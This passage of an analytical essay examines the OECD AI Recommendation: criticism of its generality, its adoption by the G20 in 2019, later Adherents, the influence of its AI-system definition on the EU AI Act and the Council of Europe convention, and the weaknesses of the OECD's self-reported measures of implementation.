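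In answers to an OECD questionnaire, some Adherent governments said that the principles were so high-level and wide-ranging that they were hard to turn into practical measures. The OECD's report to the Council does not give the number of governments that had this problem.

The loan example supports the criticism, but vagueness is only part of the problem, because even a precise Recommendation would not bind the bank. Binding laws often use loose terms such as "reasonable", and courts and regulators make them more exact case by case. The Recommendation has no court or regulator, so its terms stay loose until a national authority takes them up. The primer *Artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy, and the rule of law* (2021) similarly said that voluntary AI guidance usually lacks accountability for enforcement, and called for combining it with mandatory rules.

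Digital Policy Alert's *Operationalising the OECD AI Principle 1.3* found that governments share the same concerns about transparency but have set different requirements. Two banks could therefore face quite different duties to explain a refusal, even if both their governments follow the principle.

The OECD replies that flexible, non-binding principles suit countries with different legal systems and can keep up with the technology. In Informa Connect's *OECD Recommendation and G20 Ministerial Statement on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Jay Modrall, a competition lawyer in Brussels, agreed that the principles were general but thought it would be a mistake to ignore them, because lawmakers could easily build transparency, explainability and accountability into new rules.

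General wording can also be enough for some purposes. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* uses the requirement that AI systems "function appropriately" to object to products that do not work. A credit model that predicts defaults no better than chance fails that requirement, regardless of the context or the state of the art.

The text's generality plausibly made agreement possible. The White House and the trade unions could both welcome the text in 2019 because each could read it in its own way. The more detailed European guidelines came from appointed experts, who did not need the consent of 36 governments. Without the negotiating drafts, though, it is hard to know how much more precision the members would have accepted.

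The revisions give some support to the argument that the text lasted because it was general. The definition of an AI system, one of its most exact parts, was the first to need replacing. In its report, the OECD found the Recommendation as a whole still "fit for purpose overall", and most of the 2024 amendments added subjects without removing any. But the OECD was reviewing its own text, and a principle as general as the one that AI should be safe can hardly go out of date. Precision has also been useful. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses the OECD's definition as its example of how non-binding texts supply vocabulary to domestic law.

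The Council mostly did not use the 2024 revision to make the principles firmer. The new provisions name more risks, but several come with new qualifiers, such as "where technically feasible". The OECD has put more practical detail into separate guidance. According to the OECD's *AI risks and incidents*, all OECD members, 17 partner governments and the European Union back its Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI, which helps companies manage AI risks. The committee must next report on the Recommendation by May 2029, and at least every ten years after that.

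## The G20 in June 2019, and the use of the text since

The G20 adopted the OECD's ten provisions on 9 June 2019, eighteen days after ministers did so in Paris. The G20 is a forum in which 19 large economies and the European Union (and, since 2023, the African Union) try to agree on economic policy. It has no founding treaty or permanent staff, its chair changes every year, and all members must agree to its joint statements. Thirteen of the 19 countries had accepted the OECD text in May, but China, India, Indonesia, Russia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa had not.

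### The Tsukuba statement and its annex

Japan chaired the G20 that year and brought its trade and digital economy ministers together for the first time, in Tsukuba on 8 and 9 June. Four paragraphs of the resulting *Ministerial Statement on Trade and Digital Economy* (G20, 2019) cover AI. The ministers began with innovation, investment and help for small firms, and addressed risks in the third paragraph. There they declared themselves "committed to a human-centered approach to AI, guided by the G20 AI Principles", and wrote in the same sentence that the principles came from the OECD Recommendation and "are non-binding".

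The G20 (2019) copied all ten provisions into an annex, changed the spelling to American and credited the OECD in a footnote. It kept the call to respect "the rule of law, human rights and democratic values". It also kept the advice that governments work together "in the OECD and other global and regional fora", although eight of its 19 member countries were not in the OECD at the time.

The G20 left out nearly all of the OECD text surrounding the provisions. The annex has no preamble, and therefore no reference to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the OECD's preamble cites. It uses the terms "AI system" and "AI actors" without defining them, so a government applying it would have to use the OECD's definitions or write its own. It also omits both the clause recommending that Adherents "promote and implement" the principles and the instruction to a committee to report on progress.

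Neither the OECD nor the G20 defined "democratic values", which looks like the hardest phrase for some of the six to accept. China's constitution calls the country a "people's democratic dictatorship", so Beijing could support the phrase without conceding anything about its own system. In May, Kratsios presented the Recommendation as a commitment by "like-minded democracies". Less than three weeks later, governments that he would not have put in that group supported the same sentence. Their support is therefore weak evidence that they share the values he had in mind.

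### What the verbs commit a government to

None of the G20's wording creates a legal duty. The political weight depends on the verb, and the drafters used several.

| Where | Verb | Object | What a government took on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministers' statement | "committed to" | A human-centred approach to AI | A political promise about general direction, with the principles as a guide |
| Annex | "supports" | The five principles | Approval of their content |
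| Annex | "takes note of" | The five recommendations | Acknowledgement that they exist |
| Leaders' declaration | "commit to" | A human-centred approach to AI | The ministers' promise, repeated at a higher level |
| Leaders' declaration | "welcome" | The G20 AI Principles | Approval, with no promise to carry them out |

"Takes note of" is the weakest of these. The United Nations General Assembly said in 2001 that the phrase means neither approval nor disapproval in its own resolutions, and diplomats elsewhere generally read it the same way. In their statement, the ministers similarly described the second half of the annex as "guidance for consideration by policy makers".

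The G20 governments backed the principles more firmly than the recommendations, which is a little surprising because the recommendations are the less demanding half of the text. But the recommendations are advice to governments themselves, while the principles mostly set standards for companies and other AI actors.

The G20 leaders met in Osaka on 28 and 29 June. In paragraph 12 of their declaration (G20, 2019), they "welcome the non-binding G20 AI Principles". Elsewhere in the declaration they use a stronger verb, "endorse", for principles on infrastructure investment and on the protection of whistleblowers. The OECD later told its Council that the leaders had "endorsed" the AI principles, though it correctly wrote "welcomed" in its background note to the Recommendation.

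### How Japan may have obtained agreement

The G20 does not publish its negotiating drafts, so the finished texts are the best available evidence of what was negotiated. They suggest that any bargaining was more about the status of the principles than their content. Thirteen G20 countries had just accepted the wording and had good reason to keep it, since changes would have left them with two competing versions. The other six got a weaker commitment: the word "non-binding" in both documents, a neutral verb for the advice to governments, and no OECD committee to report on them.

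The ministers also included points alongside the principles that were likely to appeal to developing countries, such as "special attention" to their inclusion and help with building skills. They recalled that the G20's discussions of the digital economy had begun under China's chairmanship in 2016. Japan also had time to prepare, because the CDEP had approved the final wording in March. The texts do not show which of the six, if any, asked for these features.

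In September 2023, when India chaired the group, G20 leaders reaffirmed their commitment to the 2019 principles in their New Delhi declaration. The OECD's revisions do not automatically change the G20 annex. The annex still contains, for example, the 2019 provision on challenging an AI system's result, which the OECD weakened in its own text in 2024.

### Adherents since May 2019

A government that supported the annex still had to take a separate step to become an Adherent to the Recommendation, and few governments outside the OECD have done so since the day it was adopted. Malta and Ukraine had adhered by 2020, and Egypt and Singapore by December 2023, when the OECD counted 46 Adherents (its 38 members and eight others). The European Union became the 47th around the time of the May 2024 ministerial meeting.

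Saudi Arabia followed in June 2025. Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation on AI* (2025) describes the kingdom as one of ten Adherents from outside the OECD. This matches the eight from 2023 plus the European Union and Saudi Arabia, and brings the total to 48. The OECD overview page on the principles still gives 47, probably because nobody has updated it. China, India, Indonesia, Russia and South Africa had not adhered by mid-2025, six years after they supported the same principles in the G20.

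According to the OECD's *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)*, a country must now adhere to the Recommendation to join the partnership. It must also show that it actively promotes responsible AI "grounded in human rights", be able to nominate experts, and pay 20,000 euros a year. Existing members decide on each application by consensus. The partnership, founded by Canada and France, began in June 2020 as a separate initiative for joint research and pilot projects, and merged with the OECD's AI work in July 2024.

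Saudi Arabia joined the partnership in February 2026, eight months after adhering. Malta joined the same month, bringing the membership to 46 countries and the European Union, by the OECD's count. Saudi Arabia may have adhered partly to qualify for membership, but this is a guess based on the timing, and the Saudi Gazette report does not mention the partnership.

The condition applies only to new members. India, Senegal and Serbia belonged to the partnership before the merger and kept their places, though none was an Adherent in December 2023. India chaired the partnership when it merged with the OECD's work. A government can therefore help direct work based on the Recommendation without accepting it.

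### The definition in binding law

The text's clearest influence on law is its definition of an AI system. The European Union's AI Act of 2024, which sets binding rules for companies and public bodies, uses nearly all of the OECD's 2023 wording. Article 3 repeats the OECD's phrases about inferring outputs from input and about explicit or implicit objectives. The one substantial difference is that the EU moved autonomy and adaptiveness into the main definition, while the OECD covers them in a separate sentence saying that systems vary in both. Under the Act, a system must be "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" but only "may exhibit adaptiveness", so the law applies only to systems with some autonomy but can cover those that never change after deployment.

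Given its drafting history, the EU's definition is unlikely to resemble the OECD's by coincidence. The European Commission's first draft, from April 2021, defined AI as software built with techniques on an attached list, such as machine learning and statistical approaches. The final law dropped the list, and in its recitals the EU's legislators say the definition should be "closely aligned" with the work of international organisations. Influence also ran in the other direction. The 2021 draft already included "content" among the outputs of an AI system, two and a half years before the OECD added the word. The OECD settled its wording in November 2023, a month before EU negotiators reached political agreement on the Act.

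The Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which opened for signature in September 2024, is closer still to the OECD text. Its Article 2 keeps the separate sentence on autonomy and adaptiveness and changes little beyond replacing "can influence" with "may influence". The convention binds only the states that ratify it. The OECD principles are still used as a reference, and a committee report for the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly cited them alongside the convention in September 2026.

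A shared definition settles which systems a law covers, but not what the law requires of them. The AI Act, unlike the Recommendation, bans some uses of AI. The OECD's narrow contribution to these laws is to make it easier for a company to tell whether the same product counts as AI under different rules.

### Guidance for companies

The OECD's *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, issued in February 2026, gives companies more detailed advice and builds on the reference to responsible business conduct in the 2024 revision. Under OECD guidance of this type, a company should look for harm it may cause or contribute to, including through its suppliers and customers. It should then prevent or reduce the harm, check whether its measures work, and help repair damage it has done. For example, a bank that uses a credit model would test it for discrimination before any customer complained, and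 would ask the software company for the information needed for the test.

This guidance is also voluntary, but it is linked to the OECD's guidelines for multinational enterprises, which have a complaint process that the Recommendation lacks. Governments that accept those guidelines must run an office called a National Contact Point, where people can complain if they believe a company has broken the guidelines. The office can offer mediation but cannot order a remedy. For a refused loan applicant, this process would be slower and weaker than going to court, and it would help only if her complaint fell under the guidelines.

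### What the OECD's reviews measured

The OECD has reviewed the use of the Recommendation three times. The first review, published in 2021, drew on a database that, according to an OECD presentation, held over 600 policy initiatives from more than 60 countries. The second took stock of initiatives reported by May 2023. According to the OECD's *AI principles*, there were by then over 1,000 initiatives in more than 70 jurisdictions "that follow the OECD AI Principles". In the third, the 2024 report to the Council, the OECD counted 1,020 initiatives in 70 jurisdictions and concluded that Adherents were implementing the Recommendation.

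Governments report these figures themselves. Twice a year, the OECD invites a contact person in each jurisdiction to fill in a structured survey on national AI policies, including their budgets and target groups. The resulting catalogue is useful, but it has several weaknesses as evidence that the Recommendation caused the policies.

The principles are so broad that almost any AI policy matches one of them. A research grant fits the recommendation on research and development, and a programming course for the unemployed fits the one on skills, even if the officials responsible never read the OECD text. The count also depends heavily on who reports. It hardly rose between May 2023 and January 2024, from "over 1,000" to 1,020, although governments were unusually busy with AI policy in those months. Some governments also have an incentive to report many policies. The Saudi Gazette listed among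 Saudi Arabia's achievements its third place in the OECD's AI Policy Observatory, behind the United States and the United Kingdom.

The OECD's figures show that the 46 Adherents and the European Union reported 850 of the 1,020 initiatives, about 18 each. The remaining 170 came from roughly 23 jurisdictions that had not accepted the Recommendation, about seven each. Adherents reported more, but they are also richer on average and have more officials to write policies and fill in surveys. The 170 initiatives show that governments adopt AI policies without accepting the Recommendation.

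The timing of national AI strategies also does not show whether the Principles influenced them. The OECD observed that only a few countries had a strategy in 2017, while 41 Adherents had one by January 2024. But China, France, Japan and others had published plans before the Principles were adopted in May 2019, and the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 gave governments another reason to act.

For the 2024 report, the OECD also sent a questionnaire to delegates in its Working Party on AI Governance. Most of the Adherents that answered reported positive results, such as help with shaping national policy and aligning it internationally. Some lacked the technical knowledge or money to implement the principles, and several thought the principles might not be enough without regulation. Few governments answered at least some of the questions. Seventeen answered the one on the opportunities of generative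 AI, and only seven answered the one on its risks. The officials who replied were also responsible for the policy, so they were not neutral judges of its success.

### Better evidence of influence

Government documents that name the Recommendation as a source are more informative than the totals. According to the OECD, South Korea, Italy, Lithuania and Turkey drew on the principles in their national AI strategies, and Denmark and Ireland did so in public-sector guidelines. Mexico used them in recommendations on personal data and AI. The United Kingdom's 2023 white paper, in which the government asked existing regulators to apply five general principles to AI, follows the OECD text closely.

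Such references show that officials used the text, but not what the same governments would have written without it. By 2019 there were many similar lists of principles to choose from. The Recommendation probably affected the vocabulary and structure of policies more than the decision to have one. The same applies to the code of conduct for developers of advanced AI that the G7 adopted in 2023 as part of its Hiroshima Process. The law firm White & Case, in JD Supra's *AI Watch*, counts the OECD principles among the contributions to that process.

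White & Case is more sceptical that the Recommendation can achieve the larger aim of keeping national rules compatible. The differences that Digital Policy Alert found between national transparency rules support this scepticism.

The OECD has since tried to measure implementation more carefully. Its AI Index, published in February 2026, groups 28 indicators under the five recommendations to governments (OECD, 2026). The index covers only OECD members so far, and the OECD warns that it is neither a country ranking nor an absolute measure of implementation. Because the indicators follow the recommendations to governments, a country could do well on research and skills even if its banks refused loans without a usable explanation.

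The Index will give the OECD's committee better data for its next report to the Council, which is due by May 2029. But the Index began in 2026, so it allows no comparison with the years before the Recommendation. To estimate the Recommendation's effect, the committee would need to compare countries that adhered with similar countries that did not, or trace particular laws back through their drafts, as is possible with the EU's definition.
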